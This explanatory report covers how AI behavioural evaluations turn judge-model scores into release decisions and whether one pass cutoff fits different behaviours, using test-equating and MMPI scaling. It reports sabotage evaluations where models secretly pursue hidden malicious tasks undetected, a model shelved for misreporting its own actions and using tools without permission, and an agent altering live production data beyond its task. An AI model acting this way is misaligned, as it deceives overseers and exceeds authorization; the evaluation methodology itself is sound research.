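# Reusing pass thresholds across different behaviours in AI model evaluations

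## How a judged behaviour becomes a pass or a fail

A behavioural evaluation tests how an AI model tends to act, such as whether it flatters its users or resists being switched off. Capability tests, which measure what a model can do, are often easier to mark because a program can check the answer to a maths problem. Flattery has no correct answer to check against, so someone has to read each response and judge it. Since an evaluation can run to thousands of responses, researchers often give this job to a second language model.

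That second model returns a score, and the people running the evaluation choose the threshold at which a response counts as a failure. Choosing a good threshold for one behaviour takes work, so it is tempting to reuse it for every behaviour. Whether that is safe depends on what the threshold does, which is easiest to see by following a single response from start to finish.

### From one response to a release decision

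In an invented example, a user pastes in a budget for a new café and asks whether it holds up. The budget shows a profit from the third month but leaves out the rent. The target model (the model under test) replies that the plan is really solid, praises the menu pricing, and suggests in its last sentence that the user might double-check the fixed costs.

Whether that is sycophancy depends on the construct, which is the behaviour or trait that the evaluation sets out to measure. If the evaluators define sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true, the café reply shows a good deal of it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool of the same name for building behavioural evaluations. One of its constructs is the narrower "delusional sycophancy", which means validating and worsening a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs,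 such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet. Forgetting the rent is not a delusion, so the same reply belongs near the bottom of the scale on that construct.

The evaluators next write a rubric, the instructions and criteria for scoring. In this example, a reply that plainly corrects the user scores 1, and a reply that endorses the error without reservation scores 10. The judge, the language model that does the scoring, gives the café reply a 7. The reply is mostly praise, but its hint about fixed costs keeps the score below 10.

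The café reply scored 7 and the evaluators set their cutoff at 7, so it counts as sycophantic. It would not count if the cutoff were 8, or if the rule were "above 7" instead of "7 or above". Once the cutoff is applied, the café reply counts the same as a reply that scored 10, and a reply that scored 6 counts the same as one that scored 1.

The same process is repeated for 200 prompts. The judge scores 44 of the replies at 7 or above, so the observed rate of sycophancy is 22%. The last step is the gate, a decision rule that depends on one or more cutoffs. Here the company will release the model only if the observed rate is below 20%, so the model fails.

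People tend to call both numbers thresholds, which causes confusion. The 7 determines what counts as sycophancy, and the 20% is the company's policy on how much of it to tolerate. A team can debate the 20% for weeks but copy the 7 from an old configuration file, even though changing either number can reverse the decision.

Bloom follows the same steps up to the observed rate. A researcher supplies a written description of a behaviour. Language models then invent scenarios meant to bring it out and simulate the user and any software tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far the target model showed the behaviour. For their published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each pairing of model and behaviour. They reported the share of transcripts at or above the cutoff but attached no release decision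 to the results.

An observed rate also depends heavily on the scenarios behind it. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and changed only the model that played the user. One trait they tested was artificial, a habit of growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation. With most of the user-playing models, a target model instructed to behave this way scored about 6 points higher than an ordinary one. With GPT-5 playing the user, the gap was about 1 point. The café evaluation's 22% is therefore the rate of flattery on those 200 prompts, not across all the model's conversations.

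Bloom can also report the average score, which doesn't require a cutoff. But an average of 4 for sycophancy is comparable to an average of 4 for sabotage only if a point means about as much on both scales. Reusing a cutoff across behaviours depends on the same assumption. Deciding whether to release a model still requires a cutoff.

### Which way the scale points

A high score is a fail for an unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy and a pass for a wanted one such as honesty. As a result, a cutoff of 7 is a much tougher standard for one kind of behaviour than for the other.

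Suppose a team scores honesty from 1 to 10 and passes any reply that scores 7 or above. Later it decides to report dishonesty, to match its other evaluations, and converts each score by subtracting it from 11. It keeps the threshold at 7, but now fails any reply that scores 7 or above. Replies with honesty scores of 5 and 6, which used to fail, now have dishonesty scores of 6 and 5 and pass. This raises the number of passing scores from four to six out of ten. To keep the old standard, the team would have to fail every reply with a dishonesty score of 5 or above.

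The direction of the scale also changes how a judge's bias affects the results. A judge that tends to give high scores will make a model look better than it is on honesty and worse than it is on sycophancy, even if both use the same cutoff.

### Where the judge and human readers part ways

The observed rate is the share of responses that the judge marks as showing the behaviour. The true rate is the share that actually show it, by the human standard the evaluators have agreed on. To compare the two, suppose that human readers label the same 200 café-style replies. All the counts in this example are invented.

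| | Humans: sycophantic | Humans: not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 7 or above | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| Judge: 6 or below | 3 | 153 | 156 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Two quantities describe the judge's performance at this cutoff:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Here it is 27 out of 30, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that the judge flags. Here it is 17 out of 170, or 10%.

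The judge's errors lead to the wrong release decision, even though those figures look respectable. The true rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, which is well under the company's limit of 20%, but the observed rate is 22%, which is over it. Most replies don't show the behaviour, so a false-positive rate of 10% produces many mistaken flags. Of the judge's 44 flags, 17 are mistakes, or nearly two in five.

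Now raise the cutoff to 8, and suppose that the judge flags 21 of the 30 sycophantic replies and 5 of the 170 others. Sensitivity falls to 70% and the false-positive rate to about 3%. The observed rate drops to 13% and the model passes, although nobody has changed a word of its replies. (Neither cutoff gives the true figure of 15%.)

The statement "the judge has 90% sensitivity" is therefore incomplete, because the 90% applies to this judge scoring sycophancy at a cutoff of 7. If a team uses the same cutoff to evaluate sabotage, the 90% and 10% rates are not guaranteed to hold. The judge might catch nearly every case of sabotage or miss half of them, and the team cannot tell which from the sycophancy labels.

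The consequences of each kind of error also depend on the direction of the scale. A false positive, where the judge flags a behaviour that isn't there, makes a harmless reply fail a sycophancy evaluation but lets a dishonest reply pass an honesty evaluation. A team that tolerates false positives when testing for sycophancy may therefore have good reason to worry about them when testing for honesty.

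### Another behaviour, another model, another judge

A team whose cutoff works well for sycophancy might apply it to sabotage, with the same judge and target model. It might instead apply the cutoff to sycophancy in a newly trained target model, or keep the behaviour and target model and use a new judge. The sentence "we used our established threshold of 7" in a report could describe any of these.

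This report is about reusing a pass threshold for a different behaviour. Reusing one with a different model or judge is also relevant, because changing either can look just like a difference between behaviours.

Changing the target model can raise the false-positive rate even if the rubric and cutoff stay the same. For example, a model might open every reply with warm praise and then correct the user thoroughly. Human readers would call it polite and accurate, but a judge that weighs tone heavily might repeatedly give it a 7, producing more false positives for this model. In human testing, the property that fails here is called measurement invariance.

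A change of judge can matter just as much. Gupta and colleagues had several judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. With GPT-5 as the judge, a borderline reply such as the one about the café could fail on one reading and pass on the next. GPT-5's scores were especially inconsistent for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, so its consistency depended partly on the behaviour it was scoring. A cutoff set for sycophancy might therefore still work for self-preservation under one judge but not under another.

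These changes can easily happen together. Suppose a company trains a new model, upgrades its judge and adds a sabotage evaluation in the same month. If the old sycophancy figure was 22% and the new sabotage figure is 9%, the gap could come from the model, the judge, the scenarios, the cutoff or a real difference in behaviour. The team has to keep the judge and the target model fixed to learn anything about the cutoff.

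### A real gate: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), and Reuters relayed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had performed poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want of it, and had done worse than its predecessor in two areas.

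OpenAI's model fell short in two areas. The first was deception, because the model did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. In the second, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization", the model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company's summary was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

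The bar therefore covered at least two behaviours, deception and overreach, and Jain made two kinds of claim about it. The first was that the model had slipped back from its predecessor. Supporting that claim means comparing the two models on each behaviour separately, which requires tests that treat both models alike but no common standard across behaviours. Jain also said that the model was not reliable enough to release. This is harder to support, because somebody has to decide how much deception is too much and, separately, how much overreach is too much. If a company reused its deception cutoff for overreach and the cutoff did not fit, it could shelve a sound model or release one whose overreach kept scoring a 6.

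Nothing suggests that OpenAI made such a mistake, but outsiders cannot check. There is no known published cutoff behind the decision, and no known statement about whether a judge model scored the tests, though either may exist. In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as "non-public".

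OpenAI publishes a safety report, or system card, with its major models. The cards before and after GPT-6.1 Astra's at least show that the company tests these behaviours separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one group of tests for obeying restrictions and another for avoiding deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "blocker deception". Judge scores may also have been only part of the evidence for the decision, and some of the rest may never have had a score out of 10. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company combines fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and deployment, and with adversarial auditing, a form of stress test.

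Bloom's benchmarks are easier to examine because Gupta and colleagues state their cutoff, which is 7 out of 10 for all four behaviours. These include delusional sycophancy and sabotage, whose evaluations have little else in common. In the sycophancy evaluation, the judge reads a five-turn conversation and scores how far the target model went along with a delusion. In the sabotage evaluation, the target model is told to complete a hidden malicious task alongside its normal work, such as quietly raising the price of certain flights in an airline's management system, and it has 15 turns to do this undetected. A sabotage score of 7 might describe an attempt that succeeded but that any supervisor would notice, or one that was well hidden but failed. Even if 7 is the right score at which to fail a model for sycophancy, using it for sabotage seems to need a separate justification.

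## Deciding what the same cutoff should mean for two behaviours

If a team wants a score of 7 to mean the same thing for sycophancy and sabotage, it has to decide what that meaning is. Both scores could have the same wording behind them, the same amount of harm, the same rarity, or the same chance that the judge is wrong. These meanings often call for different cutoffs, so the team has to choose one meaning before it can check whether a cutoff for one behaviour also suits the other.

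### Four things a cutoff could keep equal

The easiest choice is to describe the cutoff in the same words for every behaviour. If every rubric describes a 7 as "clearly present", the team needs no reference data, the judge gets the same instruction each time, and readers of the results have a rough idea of what failed. But the phrase can mean different things for different behaviours. One sentence of unearned praise can make flattery clearly present. With sabotage, the same words might describe a serious act, or a trivial one that the judge is certain about, because "clearly present" can refer either to how much of a behaviour there is or to how sure the judge is.

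People have this trouble too. Greene's *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, a textbook chapter on a family of personality questionnaires, gives the example of the true-or-false statement "I dream frequently", which one person takes to mean once a day and another once a month. Writing the description after looking at the data partly solves this. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, experts look at the questions that pupils at a given score usually get right, then describe what those pupils can do. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) reports that critics have still called the process subjective and confusing.

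Keeping seriousness equal means that a response at the cutoff does about as much harm whichever behaviour it shows, which is close to what a release decision is about. But somebody has to decide how to weigh different harms, such as how many cases of flattering a café owner are as bad as one secretly altered airfare. Harm also depends on circumstances, since the same excessive praise is harmless for a poem and seriously harmful for a loan application. And a harm scale can miss what the evaluation was for, because a sabotage attempt that fails does little damage but may reveal a lot about what the model tends to do.

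A team can also match cutoffs by rarity, setting each one so that the same share of a reference set of responses falls at or above it. This avoids having to compare how bad the behaviours are, and it requires no human labels. It also corrects for a judge that gives high scores more readily on one behaviour than on another. However, it removes real differences in how often the behaviours occur. If models flatter people sixteen times as often as they sabotage them, the two behaviours will still have the same failure rate in the reference set. The method is also more lenient on a behaviour the more common it is, even if the behaviour is bad.

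The last candidate is the judge's error rates. If the judge catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest on both behaviours, the two observed rates can at least be trusted in a similar way. Matching the error rates requires human labels for each behaviour. Those labels depend on people having already agreed what counts as a case, so error rates can't settle the meaning of a cutoff by themselves. The team also has only one cutoff to move and two error rates to match. If it lowers the sabotage cutoff until the judge catches 90% of true cases, the false-positive rate may not be 10%.

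A flag is also less likely to be correct when the behaviour is rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Most flags in the café example were correct. At the same error rates, but with only 10 true cases in 1,000 responses, the judge would raise 9 correct flags and 99 mistaken ones.

### A case where they conflict

Suppose a team gathers 1,000 reference responses for sycophancy and 1,000 for sabotage from the same models, and has one judge score them all. All numbers in this example are invented.

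| Score | Sycophancy: share at or above | Sabotage: share at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 16% |
| 4 | 47% | 8% |
| 5 | 35% | 4% |
| 6 | 25% | 2% |
| 7 | 16% | 1% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 1% | 0.2% |

At a cutoff of 7, the judge flags 16% of the sycophancy responses and 1% of the sabotage responses. A team that wants flagged responses to be equally rare for both behaviours has two unattractive options.

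One option is to keep the sabotage cutoff at 7 and raise the sycophancy cutoff to 9, so that 1% of replies fail on each. A reply that scores 8 for sycophancy then passes. For example, a user might plan to put his life savings into a café, and the model might tell him it has rarely seen a better plan. Any reader would call that marked sycophancy, but it passes because plenty of other replies are nearly as bad.

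The team can instead keep the sycophancy cutoff at 7 and lower the sabotage cutoff to 3, so that 16% of responses fail on each behaviour. An agent told to plant a fault in a program might score 3 if it leaves one misleading comment in the code and otherwise does honest work. That is mild sabotage at most, but it now counts as a failure, just as the worst responses do.

The other aims give different cutoffs. Suppose a panel compares harms and decides that a sabotage score of 5 is about as serious as a sycophancy score of 7, because sabotage at that level has begun to cost customers money. Suppose also that human labels show the judge scores sabotage too low, so that it needs a cutoff of 4 to detect sabotage with the same sensitivity it has for sycophancy at 7.

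| What stays equal | Sycophancy cutoff | Sabotage cutoff | Sabotage responses that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 7 | 7 | 1% |
| Seriousness | 7 | 5 | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 7 | 4 | 8% |
| Rarity | 7 | 3 | 16% |

The reported rate of sabotage ranges from 1% to 16% across the rows, although the responses are the same in each. If the release rule allows a rate of up to 5%, these models pass when the cutoff is matched on wording or seriousness and fail when it is matched on sensitivity or rarity.

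For a release gate, it seems best to consider seriousness first, because releasing a model is a decision about harm. Error rates then show whether the judge finds the responses that the team considers serious enough. Rarity is better suited to noticing that a model behaves oddly for its kind. It is also imprecise at the low rates that gates need. One percent of 1,000 responses is ten, and with a count that small the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

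### What test-makers mean by linking two scales

Educational testers have been putting scores from different tests on one scale for a century, and their general term for this is linking. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes four types, drawing on earlier work by Mislevy (1992) and Linn (1993).

- Equating connects two forms of a single test, such as the spring and autumn papers of the same exam. Both forms follow one blueprint, are about equally difficult and reliable, and serve the same purpose under the same conditions.
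- Calibration connects tests that share a framework but differ in length, difficulty or other specifications. A short screening version and the full test are an example.
- Projection predicts scores on one test from scores on another, without assuming that they measure the same thing.
- Moderation is the weakest type. It matches up tests with different specifications that different groups of people took. Statistical moderation matches the score distributions, and social moderation relies on people's judgement of which scores correspond.

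The terms have shifted a little since then. *Linking and Equating* (Holland and Dorans, 2006) set out a later framework, which Moses uses and updates. Moses avoids the term "calibration" because testers use it in more than one sense. The framework also includes battery scaling, which means putting tests of different constructs on similar scales when one population takes them all.

Much of the arithmetic is simple. Linear equating converts a score x on test X into a score y on test Y by matching means and standard deviations:

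y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here μ is a test's mean and σ its standard deviation. Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution instead:

y = G⁻¹(F(x))

F gives the percentile of a score on test X, and G⁻¹ gives the score on test Y with the same percentile. In the invented case, 84% of the reference responses score below 7 for sycophancy and 84% score below 3 for sabotage, so a sycophancy score of 7 converts to a sabotage score of 3.

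The formulas can be applied to any two sets of numbers, so using them doesn't guarantee that the result is an equating. Moses lists six requirements for equating. The tests must measure the same construct, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Test-takers at every level of ability should have no reason to prefer one form over the other. The conversion should be the same whichever population supplies the data, and converting from X to Y should exactly reverse converting from Y to X.

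Many of the other requirements depend on both tests measuring the same construct. Two versions of a sycophancy test can differ in difficulty, and a conversion table can correct for that because each model has one level of sycophancy and both versions measure it. Sycophancy and sabotage tests don't measure a shared quantity. One model may flatter everybody and never sabotage anything, while another does the reverse. A table that suits the first model will be badly wrong for the second, and a table built from both kinds of model will change with the proportion of each.

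Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how far a conversion changes from one subpopulation to another. Such changes occur even between school tests, which have far more in common than flattery and sabotage do. Moses describes a conversion between the two main American college admission tests, the ACT and the SAT, that differed for men and women. Much of the difference arose because mathematics made up 25% of one total score and 50% of the other. The National Research Council recounts that when researchers linked North Carolina's state mathematics test to the national assessment, they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups.

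A strong correlation doesn't remove the problem. When Virginia changed its commercial school test in 1997, the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81 in a sample of 596 students. The National Research Council considers that high but still a sign of substantive differences, even between two tests of the same subject and grade.

The usual way to check whether two behaviours count as one construct is to have competent judges read both sets of questions and say whether they seem to measure the same thing. This account comes from a passage by Dorans and Holland, which *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* quotes and criticises. Sycophancy and sabotage fail this check on a first reading. The case for treating delusional sycophancy and ordinary sycophancy as one construct would be stronger.

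Scores that don't measure the same construct can only be linked by battery scaling, projection or moderation. The SAT's 1995 revision used battery scaling. Its designers gave the Math and Verbal scales the same mean (500) and standard deviation (110) in one reference group, the graduating seniors of 1990. A student who scored 600 on both therefore had about the same standing in each subject relative to those seniors. The equal scores didn't show that the student knew as much mathematics as English, and the Math score couldn't be used in place of the Verbal one.

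Equal rarity gives the same kind of link between two AI evaluations, but pairing results is harder. Each senior took both tests, whereas a transcript from a sycophancy evaluation has no counterpart in the sabotage evaluation because the two use different scenarios. Only the models themselves are tested in both, so a link based on pairs has as many data points as there are models.

Projection, which predicts a model's score on one behaviour from its score on another, requires data from models tested on both. It also gives different answers in each direction. Suppose sycophancy and sabotage correlate at 0.3 across models. A model two standard deviations above average on sycophancy then has a predicted sabotage score 0.6 standard deviations above average, but predicting sycophancy from that 0.6 gives 0.18 instead of the original 2. Such predictions could help a team decide which model to test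 next, but they can't convert a cutoff for one behaviour into an equivalent cutoff for the other.

Equal wording and equal seriousness are both forms of social moderation, in which people decide which score for one behaviour corresponds to a given score for another. The National Research Council considers moderated links suitable only for very general comparisons. The panel's judgement can still have value for a gate, but the company should describe it as a policy choice, not a conversion.

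### One cutoff across many clinical scales: the MMPI-2

For decades, clinical psychologists have used a single cutoff for different traits. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a true-or-false questionnaire about psychological problems. Its ten clinical scales, which include depression, paranoia and hypochondriasis, each have between 33 and 78 items. Clinicians plot all the scores on one profile and look for those above a fixed line, which was 70 on the original test and is 65 on the MMPI-2, the 1989 revision.

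These are T-scores, which express a raw score by its distance from the average of a norm group, the sample of people whose results serve as the reference. The plain version is linear:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − mean) / standard deviation

A T-score of 65 lies one and a half standard deviations above the norm group's mean, but it corresponds to different percentiles on different scales because their scores are distributed differently. Most people in the general population report few symptoms, so scores cluster at the low end with a long tail above, and the tail is longer on some scales than on others.

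De Beurs and Cloutier (2024), in *Test MultiDimensionnel de Personnalité (TMDP)*, report norms from 356 members of the public for a similar questionnaire from Montréal. Their means and standard deviations imply that someone who endorsed every item would get a linear T-score of about 83 on the social isolation scale and about 130 on the psychoticism scale, where scores bunch much more tightly near zero. The same linear T-score cutoff therefore represents a different level of endorsement on each scale.

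Tellegen and Ben-Porath (1992) devised the MMPI-2's answer, which they called uniform T-scores. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate linear T-scores in the norm group for eight of the clinical scales, separately for men and women.
2. At each percentile, average the T-scores across all those distributions. The averages form one composite distribution, which keeps the typical skew of a clinical scale.
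3. For each scale, fit a polynomial curve that turns each raw score into the composite's T-score at the same percentile.

The curve stretches some parts of a scale and compresses others. It keeps people in the same order, so someone who reported more depression symptoms than another person still has the higher depression score, but a given T-score now has a similar percentile on every scale that went through the procedure. *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants*, a study using a later version of the test, puts a uniform T-score of 65 at the 92nd percentile. The composite was never meant to be bell-shaped, although De Beurs and Cloutier describe the target of the conversion as a normal curve. On a normal curve, 65 would be slightly higher, at about the 93rd percentile.

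This is a careful way to make high scores equally rare on every scale, but the scales still differ in other ways. About 8% of the norm group scores above the cutoff on each scale, whether the disorder behind it affects one person in ten or one in two hundred, so most people above the cutoff for a rare disorder don't have it. The conversion also doesn't make a 65 on paranoia and a 65 on hypochondriasis equally serious.

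The percentile also depends on the comparison group. In De Beurs and Cloutier's example, a T-score of 65.2 on their pessimism scale is higher than the scores of 93% of the general population but only 49% of psychiatric patients.

On the later version, the validity scales, which detect careless or dishonest answering, and the interest scales keep linear T-scores instead of converted ones because their distributions look too different from the composite. Sabotage scores would probably have the same problem. *The Devil Is in the Tail*, a recent paper on a quality-of-life questionnaire, describes clinical measures on which many people get the lowest possible score. If the judge gives 95% of sabotage transcripts a 1, no formula can spread those transcripts over different percentiles.

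Psychologists can tolerate these gaps because they use a score of 65 to decide whether a scale is high enough to interpret, not to reach a final judgment. A clinician then looks at the rest of the profile and the patient, whereas an automatic release gate approves or blocks a model on the score alone.

### Who would be in the norm group?

The original MMPI compared patients with 724 friends and relatives of people at a Minneapolis hospital in the late 1930s. All of them were white, and the test's developers excluded only those under a doctor's care. Greene notes that this group set the standard profile for more than fifty years. For the MMPI-2, researchers recruited 1,138 men and 1,462 women from across the United States, according to Pearson's *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2*. An evaluation team that wants percentiles for AI models needs a similar comparison group, and it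 is hard to say what that would be.

Few models are available to recruit for a norm group. Gupta and colleagues tested 16, which took a lot of work but is still a very small norm group. Among 16 models, the 92nd percentile falls between the worst and the second worst, so one unusual model can move it. Collecting more responses from each model gives a better estimate of how those 16 behave but doesn't make the group larger. Moses uses the term "convenience norms" for a norm group made up of whoever was available when the test was built.

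The 16 models aren't independent, either. Several usually come from one company, with similar training and sometimes the same base model. A developer that releases three sizes of a model could triple its weight in the norm group without adding much variety. The team could count each family once, or weight models by how many people use them. These choices would produce different percentiles, and the team can't tell from the data which is right.

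Another problem is that the models go out of date, because AI developers replace them within months. The Anchor Test Study, which Congress requested in the early 1970s to link eight commercial reading tests, had a similar problem. It cost $1 million and used 200,000 students just to establish the norms, and the results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because publishers had changed the tests.

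A team can update the norm group or freeze it. If it updates the group every quarter and fails the most flattering 16% of models each time, the group's failure rate stays at 16% even if every developer halves the amount of flattery. If the whole industry gets worse, the standard loosens. Freezing the group avoids both problems, but the team eventually ends up comparing new models with systems that nobody uses.

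Freezing and then changing norms has its own cost. Greene describes a comparison of psychiatric patients' MMPI results under the original norms and a newer set. Only 63.5% of the profiles kept the same two highest scales, in either order. The patients' answers were identical both times. (The newer norms also used a different type of T-score, so the age of the norm group wasn't the only thing that changed.)

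A deeper difference is what the norm group represents. The Minnesotans were assumed to be more or less healthy, so a score far from their average was some evidence of a problem. Nobody has shown that the average AI model is acceptably honest. If nearly all models flatter their users, a model at the 50th percentile for flattery is typical but may still be unfit for release.

The team could instead replace the reference models with a fixed library of responses, ranging from none of the behaviour to a great deal of it, with people deciding where each one belongs. That reference would be stable, but the percentiles would depend on the mix of responses the builders included. The cutoff's meaning would then depend mainly on human judgements of how bad each response is, so the team would be back to comparing the behaviours by seriousness.

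### An attempt at equal harm

In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to build scales on which a score means the same amount of harm for different failures. Apollo was studying how well language models monitor coding agents, but its results are also evidence about rating scales.

The study covers five kinds of failure: exposing passwords and other credentials, ignoring instructions, exposing personal data, deleting things without permission, and a broad class of safety and security problems. Each has its own rubric with scores from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation). The rubrics use different criteria for harm, such as how far the damage from an exposed credential could spread or whether anyone can undo a deletion. Apollo adjusted the rubrics against one another so that a given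 score would represent comparable harm in all five.

To test the judges, the researchers took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each. This produced 2,904 trajectories, or records of everything an agent did in a session. Sixteen judges scored the trajectories. Each had the rubric for the relevant failure but was not told what the researchers had inserted, where, or how serious it was supposed to be.

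Apollo compared the scores with reference labels in two ways. Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ordering of trajectories matches the reference, with 1 for perfect agreement. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores in points. The error matters more for a fixed cutoff, because a judge that scores everything two points too low can still rank the trajectories perfectly.

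A single judge's rank correlation varied by up to about 0.15 across kinds of failure, and its mean absolute error by up to about 0.9 points. Nearly every judge did better on deletions, and most did worst on ignored instructions. The strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, performed more evenly across the five kinds of failure. So rubrics designed to match did not make every judge equally accurate on every failure. An extra 0.9 points of average error is enough to move responses across a cutoff of 7.

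In one of Apollo's examples, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. In another, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference score was 2. GPT-5.5 gave both a 7, so with a cutoff of 7, the harmless case fails along with the harmful one. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them a 3 and a 5, so both pass at the same cutoff.

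The spread between failures could come from the reference labels rather than the judges. Models produced these labels too, through a longer process in which they were told which failure the researchers had inserted. Apollo refined that process until its labels matched the team's own intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. The labels may still have been less reliable for ignored instructions than for deletions, which would make good judges look worse on ignored instructions.

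The mix of trajectories could also affect the correlation. If the deletions ranged from trivial to disastrous while most ignored instructions were moderately serious, the deletions would be easier to rank, and an equally good judge would get a higher correlation on them. Mean absolute error ignores direction, so a larger error on instructions doesn't show whether the cutoff there is too strict or too lenient.

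The central claim that equal scores mean equal harm is also untested. Apollo compared each judge's deletion scores with reference scores for deletions, and its credential scores with reference scores for credentials. A judge could match both perfectly even if a 7 for deletions were far worse than a 7 for credentials, because the reference labels follow the same rubrics as the judges. Testing the claim would mean showing people a deletion and a leaked credential with the same score and asking which did more harm. If they picked the deletion nearly every time, the shared score would not represent equal harm. Moses recounts how Thurstone worked out in the 1920s how to build a scale from such paired comparisons.

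Apollo's task was also easier than setting a shared cutoff for sycophancy and sabotage, because all five failures it considered happen in coding sessions and its scale measures harm to an organisation. Sycophancy mostly harms the person being flattered, even if they enjoy it.

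## Checking a cutoff against human labels, behaviour by behaviour

After a team decides what a cutoff should mean, it has to find the score that matches. For each behaviour separately, people have to read a sample of responses, decide which ones show the behaviour badly enough to count, and compare those decisions with the judge's scores.

### From labels to a cutoff

The procedure has four steps:

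1. For one behaviour, pick responses from across the judge's whole range of scores. If the behaviour is rare, almost everything in a purely random sample will score 1 or 2.
2. Ask people to label each response as showing the behaviour or not, without telling them the score.
3. At each possible cutoff, work out the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.
4. Choose the cutoff whose errors cost the least.

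Readers shouldn't know the judge's score, because someone who knows that a response got an 8 will look for reasons for that score. The team should also hide the judge's written explanation and the name of the target model. It helps to have three readers label each response, so that the team can take the majority label and see how often readers disagree. If readers can't agree on what counts as a case of the behaviour, moving the cutoff won't help, and the team should rewrite the definition first.

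In an invented example, a team tests for deception and deference. Deception means misleading the user, and deference means doing what the user asks while withholding a judgement they needed to hear. Readers label responses until they have 50 cases and 50 non-cases of each behaviour, and the team treats each set of 50 as a fair sample.

| Cutoff | Deception: cases caught | Deception: non-cases flagged | Deference: cases caught | Deference: non-cases flagged |
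|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 22 | 47 | 10 |
| 5 | 49 | 12 | 44 | 4 |
| 6 | 47 | 6 | 35 | 2 |
| 7 | 45 | 3 | 25 | 1 |
| 8 | 36 | 1 | 13 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 7, the judge catches 90% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 6% of the others. At the same cutoff, it catches only half of the deferential ones. The judge's scores do separate deferential responses from the rest, but at a lower point on the scale. At a cutoff of 5, it catches 88% of the deferential responses and wrongly flags 8% of the others, which is close to its performance on deception at 7.

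To choose between cutoffs, the team has to say how bad each kind of error is. The expected cost per response is:

cost = π × (1 − sensitivity) × C_miss + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate) × C_false

Here π is the true rate of the behaviour, and C_miss and C_false are the weights given to a missed case and a mistaken flag. Suppose that 10% of responses show each behaviour and that a miss is five times as bad as a mistaken flag. In 1,000 responses, a deference cutoff of 7 gives 50 misses and 18 mistaken flags, for a weighted total of 268. A cutoff of 5 gives 12 misses and 72 mistaken flags, for a total of 132, and no other cutoff in the table gives a lower total. With the same weights, the best cutoff for deception is 7 rather than 5, with a total of 104.

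A miss may not be exactly five times as bad as a mistaken flag, but the choice of cutoff doesn't depend on the exact ratio. A cutoff of 5 still gives the lowest weighted error for deference if a miss is between 2 and 18 times as bad as a mistaken flag, and the same is true of a cutoff of 7 for deception if a miss is between 2 and 13.5 times as bad.

The true rate of the behaviour can matter more. If only 1% of responses are deferential, mistaken flags account for most of the expected loss, and the deference cutoff with the lowest expected loss becomes 8. That result depends on the judge having flagged none of the 50 non-cases at 8, which is weak evidence because a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would also flag none of them about one time in thirteen. If the false-positive rate at 8 were 5%, that cutoff would be no better than 5. The team should label more non-cases before moving the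 cutoff to 8.

If a gate depends on an overall rate, the team also has to consider that misses and mistaken flags can cancel out. With a true rate of 10%, a deference cutoff of 6 gives an observed rate of 10.6%, while a cutoff of 5 gives 16%. So 6 is better for estimating the rate, even though 5 is better for finding individual deferential replies. The close match at 6 is partly luck, because with a true rate of 1% the same cutoff would give an observed rate of 4.7%.

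### Undoing the effect of uneven sampling

Picking responses from across the score range saves a lot of reading, but it distorts the error rates unless the team corrects for it. In another invented example, a judge scores 1,000 responses for flattery, and readers label 50 from each part of the scale.

| Judge's score | Responses | Labelled | True cases among those labelled | Estimated true cases in all |
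|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 800 | 50 | 2 | 32 |
| 4–6 | 120 | 50 | 20 | 48 |
| 7–10 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 64 |

If the team counts each label equally, the judge flags 40 of 62 true cases at a cutoff of 7, a sensitivity of 65%. But each labelled response at the bottom of the scale represents 16 responses, while each one at the top represents fewer than two. When the team weights the labels to account for this, the judge flags about 64 of 144 true cases, or 44%, and the false-positive rate falls from 11% to 2%.

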